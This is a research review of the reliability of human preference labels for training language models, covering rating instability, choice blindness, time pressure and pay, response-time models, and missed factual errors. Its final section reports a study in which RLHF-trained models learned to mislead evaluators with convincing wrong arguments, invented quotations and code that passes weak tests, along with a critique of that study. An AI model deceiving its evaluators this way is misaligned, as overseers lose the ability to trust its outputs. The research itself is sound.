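Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgments in two public datasets. Neither was designed for a retest, and both contain scores instead of choices between answers.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants rated up to four answers to their opening message by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on earlier scores. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. These scores measure the perceived harmfulness of user prompts, not of AI replies.

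Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar items that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within each person's ratings. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

However, both figures include items that are similar but not identical, which weakens them. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical answers, and people may have good reason to score different answers differently. An appendix to the paper also gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the first rate because both use the same threshold for similar prompts.

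The PluriHarms figure has a bigger problem because it counts some expected differences in ratings as inconsistency. No prompt appears in the dataset twice, and the 673 observations come from only seven pairs of similar prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs equivalent. In the other four, they expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful, for example because it targeted younger children. Yet the 35.7% includes every gap of 15 points or more in all seven pairs. According to the appendix, in 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, people rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as expected. Li and colleagues generated their prompts in graded series from benign to harmful, so two similar prompts may differ in harm by design.

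On the three equivalent pairs, which give a fairer estimate, 29% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. The average scores for these two prompts were also 15 points apart, so either the wording affected many people's scores or the prompts were not quite equivalent.

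The best evidence from PRISM is a set of 44 cases in which one person gave different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The cases were not matched on the rest of the conversation or the other answers on screen, which may have affected the scores. A plain greeting may look poor beside a livelier one, for example. The researchers also selected cases with large gaps, so the 44 can't show how often people score an identical answer consistently.

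### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into four categories, each with its own remedy.

| Category | Meaning | Example, with one person's scores | Share of cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but answers anyway | A correct answer about the rules of geocaching: 89 and 15 | 57% | Exclude or give less weight |
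| Constructed preference | The person forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 32% | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the task or the answer | A reply that merely repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | 9% | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though it may not be settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 2% | Use for training |

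The last category contains only one case because the sample included only unstable scores, which excluded stable preferences. The 2% is therefore not an estimate of how common genuine preferences are.

Whether a person's different scores for the same reply reflect a non-attitude or a constructed preference depends on the content. The same reader could find the reply about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive the next, so both scores may reflect something the reader values. A routine greeting doesn't invite different viewpoints in this way. To distinguish the two, the researchers coded each case on five features, including the type of content, the quality of the answer and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it.

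Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They had already decided that nobody could have a real preference about such exchanges, which made this result almost inevitable, though they take it as a sign that the categories capture a real distinction. They acknowledge that they were interpreting the content and could not observe what annotators were thinking, and that a very unstable preference can look exactly like a non-attitude. The categories are more useful for choosing remedies than for counting cases.

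### Harm verdicts that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency, which involves no repeated items. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's scores within a theme / variance expected if the same number of prompts were drawn at random

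A ratio near 1 means a person's scores vary as much within a theme as across all the prompts. The researchers then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote, with a score of 50 as the boundary between harmful and harmless. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the annotators instead of from all of them, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half.

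The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, since 17 and 11 make 28 of 150. Removing the less consistent half changes only 17 verdicts, or 11%. The paper also says this filtering raises average harm scores by 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves, and dropping one half would move the overall average by about 6 or 7 points.

It is also doubtful that the ratio measures inconsistency. Each theme can include both mild and dangerous prompts, so an annotator who distinguishes them well will give widely spread scores and look less consistent than someone who gives every privacy prompt an 80. This may partly explain why "consistent" annotators rated prompts as more harmful on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as evidence that unstable judgments tend to be more lenient. Some verdicts would also change if the researchers dropped half the annotators at random, so attributing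 the 17 flips to inconsistency requires that comparison. The researchers leave open whether this kind of filtering would improve a reward model.

### Choices swapped without the annotator noticing

Wu tested whether annotators recognise their own choices, using a method from psychology. In the original experiment, researchers asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, then secretly switched the photographs. Most people did not notice, an effect the researchers called choice blindness.

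Each of Wu's 50 participants made 20 choices between two AI answers from the Anthropic dataset. After half of the choices, Wu showed the participant the chosen answer alone on a new page and asked for a reason. On four of those pages, Wu showed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Thirty-nine participants missed all four.

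One participant had preferred an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the page showed an answer that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information". AI raters sorted all 200 explanations by content, and Wu then checked the results. Of the explanations, 21% drew on the swapped-in answer, 34.5% still fitted the original choice, and 35.5% were too vague to tell, as in "Good response. I like it". The remaining 9% were the detected swaps.

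The experiment shows that a written reason is poor evidence of why someone made a choice. In 42 cases, people cited details of an answer they had rejected as their reasons for choosing it. Developers who ask annotators to explain their labels can't treat a plausible explanation as proof that the label is sound.

Failing to object to a swap doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary. Participants made their choices with both answers in view, before any swap. Afterwards they may have trusted the page to show their choice correctly, or forgotten which answer contained which details. The explanations that fitted the original choice suggest that many participants partly remembered it. Nine participants who had objected to none of the swaps described the manipulation in the final questionnaire.

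The 91% also doesn't measure how many preference labels are wrong, because ordinary labelling software records the first click and doesn't switch the answers. Wu argues that an annotator who notices a swap but says nothing leaves the same faulty record as one who misses it. This is true, but it matters only if something has corrupted the record. Wu also cites studies in which accepting a swapped choice altered people's later preferences, so misleading feedback could affect later labels. Wu would have had to present the same pairs again to learn whether the original choices were stable, but leaves that to future work.

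### Inattention and other objections

Inattention could explain many of these results, since a hurried annotator may miss a swap or give the same greeting different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and judge clear cases consistently. They add that it varies with wording and content, which inattention alone would not explain.

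The hate-speech study supports the first part of this reply. Its 74.5% figure covers only the 22 of 28 people who passed every attention check, and including the other six gave a similar rate. But the checks were obvious examples of hate speech, so passing them shows that people were reading but not that they thought carefully about borderline texts. Abercrombie and colleagues accept that inattention may account for some of the inconsistency in their four-task study. Inattention is probably only part of the explanation.

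A second objection is that an annotator's scores can change while their choices stay the same. An annotator who rates everything 20 points lower on a bad day will still rank two answers in the same order. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that using a slider takes more thought than ranking and adds some noise to each person's scores. The rates from PRISM and PluriHarms therefore can't be used as a flip rate for preference labels. The October 2026 retest shows that pairwise choices are unstable too, but it included only ten people.

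The other samples are also small. Ghafouri and colleagues had 15 participants and two pairs of harm prompts in their own survey on the effect of wording. They agree that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in the data developers use, or how much they affect the finished models.

Some researchers expect unstable choices to average out in a large dataset. The hate-speech study partly supports this: the majority label from 22 people stayed the same for 88.4% of items, compared with 74.5% for an individual's label. But many preference datasets have only one label per comparison. Averaging also fails when the same wording sways most people in the same direction.

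Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some reward models estimate how reliable each annotator is and adjust for it. But they argue that one noise estimate can't handle all four categories, because an annotator with a non-attitude has no preference to recover.

### Repeated items as a check

Developers can measure stability by asking annotators to judge some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, in a later session or with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, a project pays 50 cents for each of 10,000 labels, and 500 repeats add $250 to its $5,000 budget.

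They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is a small number for pairwise choices. If someone's true consistency is 70%, the measured rate over 20 repeats will usually fall between 50% and 90%, a range that includes the 50% expected from random clicking. With 100 repeats, the margin shrinks to about 9 points either way, which is enough to distinguish that annotator from one who clicks at random. Pooling results from all annotators gives a more precise estimate for the dataset as a whole.

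An annotator who chooses differently when shown the same pair again may be careless, may have no preference, or may be making a close call between two good answers. Repeating the pair doesn't show which explanation is correct, or which of the two conflicting choices was right. An "unsure" option helps because it lets annotators report a close call instead of having to choose.

High consistency can be misleading too. Someone who always clicks the left-hand answer will look perfectly stable unless the developers switch the positions on the repeat. An annotator who always interprets "helpful" differently from the developers will also look stable. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators to uncover such differences. Developers need to compare the choices with gold labels to find a stable preference for longer or more confident answers.

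Asking annotators to label the same items again can also create some of the inconsistency it is meant to measure. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* cites Krippendorff's warning that retesting can add to carelessness and distraction, and that tired annotators tend to lower their standards.

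## Time per comparison and what haste costs

An annotator comparing two 350-word answers to a 50-word prompt has 750 words to read. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, a review of 190 studies, Brysbaert estimates that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, reading everything once takes just over three minutes, not counting time to reread passages, look things up or weigh the answers against each other. People reading in a second language need longer.

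Annotators often spend less time on a comparison than they would need to read both answers in full, and some employers set deadlines too short to allow it. The damage to the labels is harder to establish, because people also decide quickly when one answer is obviously better.

### Measured times

In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators judged pairs from the Anthropic dataset. The median comparison took 47 to 48 seconds, not counting long idle pauses. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness half of the same dataset and left out the longest tenth. The prompt and answers together averaged 356 words, which take about 90 seconds to read. If the pairs in the two studies were similar in length, the *PERSONAJUDGE* annotators spent roughly half the time needed to read them in full.

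Annotators need much more time to compare longer, harder material. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to deliberately challenging queries. When they also had to mark the passages they liked and disliked, the average rose by only 9%, to 455 seconds. They apparently spent most of their time reading and comparing, so a project saves little time by asking for less detailed feedback.

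De Langis and colleagues also recorded what their 300 crowdworkers read, by blurring all the text on the screen so that they had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. The workers rested the mouse on about 55% of the words in the answers. Some skipping is expected, since readers pass over words such as "a" and "the", but the workers skipped more towards the end of an answer, and more of the answer they rejected (about 22 words on average) than of the one they chose (about 16). Many seem to decide partway through and stop reading. That is sensible if the first half of an answer is nonsense, but it means they can miss a mistake in the second half of a promising one.

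### Pay, timers and targets

Under payment by the task, an annotator's hourly income depends on speed:

hourly pay = 60 × fee per task / minutes per task

At 50 cents a label, an annotator who reads all 750 words earns at most $9.50 an hour, while one who clicks after 48 seconds earns $37.50. Unless the buyer checks the labels, annotators earn less by working carefully.

Pay varies widely. A Venezuelan worker in Colombia earned between 5 and 25 US cents per task across five platforms, according to an AFP report published by Dawn as *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). The labelling company Scale AI told AFP that its pay bands are clear and that its hourly rates match or exceed local minimum wages. Specialists can earn $150 an hour or more, according to bianet.

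Hourly pay removes the direct reward for speed, but a time target can bring it back. Most of the public evidence on targets comes from workers. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025 by the Alphabet Workers Union-Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them. The two groups found respondents through social media and worker networks between April and July 2025, so people with complaints may have been more likely to reply. The sample includes search raters, content moderators and writers as well as AI trainers.

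In the survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for their tasks. More than half of this group felt the time was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% had at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on because of the limit, and 33% did so frequently every week. Skipping avoids a careless label, but if everyone skips the longest texts, the dataset may contain too few of them.

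In the interviews, a worker for the contractor Telus described having five minutes to check whether each video broke the rules, with no pay for extra time. A former worker for Outlier, a Scale AI subsidiary, had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. Reading about 1,200 words would take the full five minutes. Some Outlier projects also set a maximum time for each task, after which it expired and the worker lost all pay for it. Workers near that limit had a reason to guess, since they would earn nothing for an unfinished task. These are individual accounts, so they can't show how common such rules are.

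Google's contractors have made similar complaints for several years. Alba (2023) spoke to six of them for *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* and saw documents that set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Under the guidelines, raters were to judge misleading content from what they already knew or a quick web search, and did not have to do a rigorous fact check. Ed Stackhouse, who worked for the contractor Appen, said an automated system flagged people who took too long.

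Google disputed the claim about automated flagging and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Appen did not respond. Google also said the ratings don't directly affect its models' output and are only one way it promotes accuracy.

By 2025, many of the complaints came from people working through GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. One subcontracted rater told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checked facts all day under close monitoring, with five minutes per task. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic's content moderators had to maintain 97% accuracy. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer, and Google replied that the workers were Hitachi's employees. Google later said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for working conditions, and that Google audits suppliers against a code of conduct (Goreja, 2025, *Over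 200 Google AI raters laid off*). Google did not say in either statement whether the targets allow enough time.

### A model of speed and accuracy

Psychologists often describe the trade-off between speed and accuracy with the drift-diffusion model. A person gathers noisy evidence about two options and chooses when the running total reaches a threshold on one side or the other. The drift is the average rate at which evidence accumulates in favor of the better option. A higher threshold means more caution. If the noise is set to 1, then

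P(better option chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × drift × threshold))

mean decision time = (threshold / drift) × tanh(drift × threshold)

where tanh is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) applies the model to preference labels by setting the drift equal to the difference between the two answers' scores. The time units are arbitrary.

| Comparison | Drift | Threshold | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
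|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium pair, careful annotator | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Medium pair, hurried annotator | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| Easy pair, careful annotator | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Easy pair, hurried annotator | 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 0.19 |
| Hard pair, careful annotator | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |

Halving the threshold on the medium pair cuts the mean decision time by about 70% and reduces accuracy from 88% to 73%. This is attractive to someone paid by the task, but it gives the buyer more than twice as many wrong labels.

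Haste also changes what a reward model learns. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes a threshold of one half, which turns the first formula into the Bradley-Terry model. A score gap of 1 then produces a 73% majority. Careful annotators with a threshold of 1 would give the same pair an 88% majority, which corresponds to a gap of 2 under the Bradley-Terry model. Hurried choices therefore make answers look closer in quality than careful choices do. If everyone hurried equally on every pair, all the gaps would shrink by the same proportion and the ranking would stay the same. If people hurry mainly when the answers are long, the gaps between long answers shrink more than the rest.

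These percentages can't be applied directly to real labelling, because the basic model assumes that evidence about both options arrives steadily from the start, as it might when someone chooses between two pictures. An annotator who is still reading answer A has no evidence about answer B, and the decisive evidence may be a single wrong number in the last paragraph.

Annotators also spend most of their time reading, which the basic model leaves out. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) mentions an extended version that adds "non-decision time" for processing the options. Suppose an annotator reads for 189 seconds and then deliberates for 10. Halving the threshold would save about 7 seconds out of 199. To save much more, the annotator has to skip text, and how much that harms the label depends on what the skipped text contained.

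The trade-off reverses if the worse answer sounds more convincing, because the drift then points toward that answer. With a drift of −1, an annotator picks the better answer 27% of the time at a threshold of 0.5 but only 12% of the time at a threshold of 1. Extra deliberation therefore makes the mistake more likely, unless the annotator uses the time to find new information. In the model, haste also adds only random error, but an annotator who reads just the openings will systematically favor answers that open well.

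### Whether fast labels are bad labels

Speed is an unreliable sign of a bad label, as the table shows. The careful annotator is both faster and more accurate on the easy pair than on the hard one. A 73% accuracy rate can come from a hurried choice on a medium pair or a slow choice on a hard pair.

In the basic model, time doesn't even help identify mistakes on a single pair. If the annotator starts out neutral and keeps the same threshold, right and wrong choices take equally long on average. Discarding that person's fastest choices on the pair would remove equal shares of the correct and incorrect labels.

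De Langis and colleagues' data also contradict the simple rule. Three annotators judged each pair. Those who disagreed had read more slowly than those who agreed, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, and had moved between the prompt and the answers slightly more often. The amount of text covered did not differ significantly between the two groups. Annotators who agreed reread sections more often, but those who disagreed went back and forth between the two answers more often.

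The most likely explanation is that hard pairs cause both slow reading and disagreement. However, the study is a weak test of extreme haste because the researchers recruited only people with approval ratings of at least 95%, dropped the 1.9% of trials in which someone viewed less than a tenth of the words, and used an interface that some participants said slowed them down. It also measured agreement rather than accuracy.

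In a small experiment on a related task, a change of format made annotators both faster and more accurate. In *Enhancing the Preference Extractor in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), four annotators recorded the preferences users had expressed in conversations. Each labelled 288 items as full conversations and 288 in a simpler format. The simpler format cut the average total time from 4.08 hours to 2.92 and raised accuracy from 73% to 84%. The annotators were not choosing between answers, but the result shows that the reason for a time saving matters, because a clearer screen can save time without any loss of care, whereas a shorter deadline makes people do less.

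There is little direct evidence that haste causes worse preference labels. A convincing test would randomly assign annotators to different time limits, give them the same pairs, and check their choices against gold labels. None of the studies described here did this. The workers' accounts and the reading times do establish that annotators were under time pressure and skipped text. Some harm is therefore very likely, particularly where the difference between two answers appears far into the text, but its size is unknown.

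### Using response time to measure preference strength

Some researchers treat speed as useful information about how much better one answer is. The two formulas above can be combined to give

score gap = threshold × (share choosing A − share choosing B) / mean decision time

For the medium pair and a careful annotator, that is 1 × (0.88 − 0.12) / 0.76, or 1. For the hard pair it is 1 × (0.73 − 0.27) / 0.92, or 0.5.

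*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) used this kind of estimate in an algorithm that searches for the best option with a limited number of questions. Adding response times improved the results on three real-world datasets. They helped most when preferences were strong, because choices alone carry little information in those cases. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 3 gives a 95% majority and a gap of 5 gives 99%. Telling these majorities apart takes many labels, but the mean decision time is about a third shorter at the larger gap.

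Later work extended the idea. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) covers other models of decision making and points out that ordinary time stamps are enough to recover response times, even in experiments not designed to study them. *Preference Learning with Response Time* assumes everyone shares the same underlying scores. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* drops that assumption and gives each annotator a separate drift.

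The formula's weak point is that it relies on an assumed threshold. Suppose a developer assumes a threshold of 1, but the annotator is hurrying at 0.5. For the medium pair, the formula gives (0.73 − 0.27) / 0.23, or 2, when the true gap is 1, so the annotator's haste makes the preference look twice as strong as it is. The 2024 paper acknowledges a version of this problem, warning that reliable response times may be hard to get from crowdworkers because their attention varies. It suggests using eye tracking to filter out unreliable responses.

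In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the problem by comparing each annotator's response times only with that annotator's other times. They sort one person's comparisons from fastest to slowest and train the reward model to put wider score gaps on the faster ones. Only the order counts, so a five-minute break does no more harm than any other slow response. They also suggest grouping comparisons by text complexity, because long texts take more time.

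In Kaufmann and colleagues' synthetic tests, the method needed 61 to 83% of the data to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Shuffling the response times removed the advantage, so the gain came from the times. But those times were simulated, and in the experiment with language models, the researchers used agreement between annotators instead of response times to identify strong preferences. Sorting each annotator's responses separately also can't correct for someone who works carefully in the morning and rushes in the evening, unless the sessions are kept apart.

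He and colleagues had less success with real behavior. They logged what annotators looked at, in what order and for how long, then gave examples of these records to a language model to help it predict the same person's choices. The records often made its predictions worse. The annotators' spoken explanations of their past choices helped most. The study tested how well the model predicted individuals' choices, not how well it estimated the strength of their preferences, but it suggests that raw timing data is hard to interpret without a model of what produced it.

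### The limits of minimum-time filters

Developers can reject any label that is submitted too quickly. This rule is easy to apply and catches people who click through long answers in a few seconds or have an AI choose for them, but it works poorly as a general measure of care.

A single minimum time doesn't suit texts of different lengths. The items in de Langis and colleagues' sample ranged from 52 to 825 words, which take from about 13 seconds to nearly three and a half minutes to read. A 30-second minimum would reject honest work on the shortest items and accept someone who had read only a seventh of the longest. Setting the minimum in seconds per word fixes this but still penalises annotators who rightly reject a nonsensical answer after one line.

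The recorded time also includes any time the page was open but the worker wasn't reading. A worker who learns of the minimum can choose at once and wait before submitting. If the filter removes many easy pairs along with the careless clicks, the remaining data will overstate how often people disagree.

A very fast label is better used as a reason to check again. Developers can compare the time it took with the annotator's usual time and with other people's times on the same pair, then ask for a second judgment. De Langis and colleagues suggest adding comprehension questions about the later parts of the answers to test whether the annotator read that far. Such checks work only if annotators have enough time to read the text. Stiennon and colleagues kept labelers partly for working fast enough. A project that enforces a maximum time may be rejecting some of its most careful annotators.

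## Factual claims that annotators cannot easily check

Annotators can tell whether an answer is clear, polite or repetitive by reading it, but reading it often isn't enough to tell whether it is true. The relevant fact may be in a source that the labelling screen doesn't show, it may take training to recognize, or it may take longer to check than the task allows. Annotators still have to choose an answer, and without checking, they can go only by what the screen shows, such as tone, length, detail and citations.

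When annotators rely on cues that favor the wrong answer, they make systematic errors. In two tests with known answers, people working without help answered correctly about three-quarters of the time. They did much worse when a model argued for a wrong answer and they had three minutes to check it against a long story.

### One pair of answers and a vote

Suppose a user asks for the boiling point of water on the summit of Everest. Answer A is "about 70°C, because the air is so thin." Answer B is "exactly 86.3°C," with the explanation that air pressure at the summit is 60% of the pressure at sea level, and a tip about cooking times. Answer A is right. B's temperature follows from its pressure figure, but the real pressure at the summit is about a third of sea-level pressure.

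B's mistake is a single number. Even a close reading won't reveal it, because B doesn't contradict itself and nothing on the screen shows that the number is wrong. An annotator who doesn't look it up may well prefer B for its precision and explanation.

Suppose 25% of annotators check and choose A 95% of the time, while the other 75% go by appearance and choose A 30% of the time. Then

P(A chosen) = 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.46

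The correct answer gets 46% of the votes and loses. Asking more people makes this outcome more certain, as the middle column shows.

| Annotators voting | Chance that A wins if 25% check | Chance that A wins if 50% check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 63% |
| 5 | 43% | 72% |
| 25 | 35% | 90% |
| 101 | 22% | Over 99% |

The majority favors A once 31% of annotators check the claim. Adding votes makes the wrong result more likely below that share and the right result more likely above it. A "cannot judge" option can have the same effect as more checking. If 25% of annotators checked and two thirds of the others chose that option, checkers would make up half of the remaining voters.

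Agreement rates would not reveal the problem, because two annotators from this group agree on the pair 50% of the time, the same rate as if everyone were guessing. A developer could easily mistake the pair for a close call, even though one answer is plainly wrong and most annotators have a clear preference, though they split between the two answers.

### Confident wording and missed errors

The example holds only if a wrong answer can look better than a right one. To test this, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, gave five language models a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. The models then summarized articles, described products and answered how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5, and another marked its errors. The researchers also checked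 300 answers themselves.

| Style of answer | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Request misrepresented, crowdworkers | Request misrepresented, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers reported factual errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did in ordinary answers, and less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. The researchers found the most errors in assertive answers and the fewest in cautious ones, while the crowdworkers reported the opposite pattern. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The figures leave out refusals, which made up 24% of the cautious answers.

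The 300 answers covered five styles, including two that varied the complexity of the language, so each of the researchers' rates comes from about 60 answers at most. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could be two or three answers. The gap between researchers and crowdworkers is far too large to be explained by the small sample, although the researchers acknowledge that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased.

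The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two answers, which left little time for searching. They also missed most cases in which an answer misrepresented the request, such as a summary that changed information from the article. Everything they needed to catch those errors was on the screen, so a lack of sources explains only part of the problem.

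In a separate experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each of ten error types lowered an answer's overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations lowered it much less. The researchers conclude that a single preference score under-represents both. However, they relied on errors that crowdworkers had marked, and crowdworkers miss most factual errors. The small effect may therefore mean that people don't mind false claims or that they don't notice them.

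Answers that seemed more assertive received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may also sound more assured, so this doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher scores. Annotators do let their general impression of an answer affect how they judge its facts. When the researchers showed annotators an answer written for a different prompt, the annotators marked it as less factual, although its claims were no less true.

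### How often people choose the more accurate answer

Hosking and colleagues collected ratings, but Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested choices directly in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* They had one model write two long factual answers to each prompt and then planted errors in one of them. Three annotators judged every pair. The annotators declared a tie 18% of the time. When they did pick an answer, they chose the one without planted errors 76.8% of the time. Counting each tie as half right gives an accuracy of 72%.

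Because the same model wrote both answers, the wrong one had no obvious advantage in tone. Mistakes on such pairs should be closer to random error, so taking a majority vote should help. If the annotators' mistakes were independent and the pairs equally hard, a majority of three would be right about 86% of the time. The Everest pair is different because its wrong answer is also more impressive.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) compared votes by visitors to Arena, a public comparison site, with the choices of graduate students, who spent three to five minutes per comparison and checked facts with a search engine. Visitors agreed with the students 73 to 83% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 79 to 90% of the time. The paper attributes the gap mostly to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama-2-13B in 81% of the visitors' votes, but in 87% and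 89% of the two students' choices.

Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, reached a much more negative conclusion. It reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, which a voter could have worked out in a minute. In another, the winning answer placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

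Surge AI competes with unpaid voting, and it doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them or how it counted ties. If visitors had voted at random, a reviewer would have disagreed with about half of their votes. If the 52% figure were right, Arena votes would carry no information about quality, which is hard to reconcile with the students' results. The examples show that false answers can win, but not how often they do.

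*Chatbot Arena* also has a conflict of interest, since it describes the site's own data. The votes it tested compared a strong model with two weaker ones, which should be easier for visitors to judge than closely matched models. The true rate of mistaken votes on today's models could be well above the students' figures but still far below Surge AI's.

### Citations that do not support the claim

Citations should help annotators check claims by showing them where to look, but annotators can also treat citations as another sign of quality without checking them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied about 12,000 votes on AI systems that search the web and cite pages. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to split the answers into claims and decide whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was unrelated.

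They then added the number of each kind of citation to a Bradley-Terry model of the votes. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. With either coefficient, an answer with a one-unit advantage on the researchers' normalized scale would get about 57% of the votes against an otherwise equal answer. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Voters apparently rewarded the presence of a citation and seldom opened the cited page.

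Miroyan and colleagues stress that the link between irrelevant citations and votes is a correlation. Answers with many irrelevant citations might be more thorough in ways that voters value. Their "irrelevant" category also includes inferences that depart only slightly from the source, which some readers would accept. A controlled test would show people the same answer with its citations swapped. Three experts agreed with the voters on 68% of 100 votes, leaving out ties, so the voters were not clicking at random.

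### Persuasive arguments under a time limit

In all these cases, the wrong answer looked good by accident or because researchers asked for a certain tone. More worryingly, RLHF may teach a model to make wrong answers convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judged a model's output before and after RLHF.

In the first task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people through Upwork, showed them the story, the two options and the argument, and gave them three minutes to decide which option was right. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, and a person reading at an average speed would get through less than a fifth of that in three minutes. In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to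 decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests.

Each task used 250 questions, and the evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after training. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judged correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

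| Task | What training rewarded | False positives before | False positives after | All judgments wrong before | All judgments wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | A reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories | A reward model trained on Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

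Training barely improved the models' correctness, but people approved their outputs more often. Carelessness doesn't explain the increase, because evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgment about a story and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used the full three minutes both before and after the models were trained. They spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds, up from 540).

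The trained models' arguments were more consistent and sometimes included invented quotations or statistics. Their wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every one of the three to five tests an evaluator had written. Programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll on ICLR Blogposts in 2026, describes problems they found in the original paper's code when they set out to build on it. The training software cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model. When given the full and shortened versions to compare, GPT-4o classified 86 to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the options and the argument, without the story.

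A model trained this way can learn which arguments score well but has little chance to learn which answer is right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

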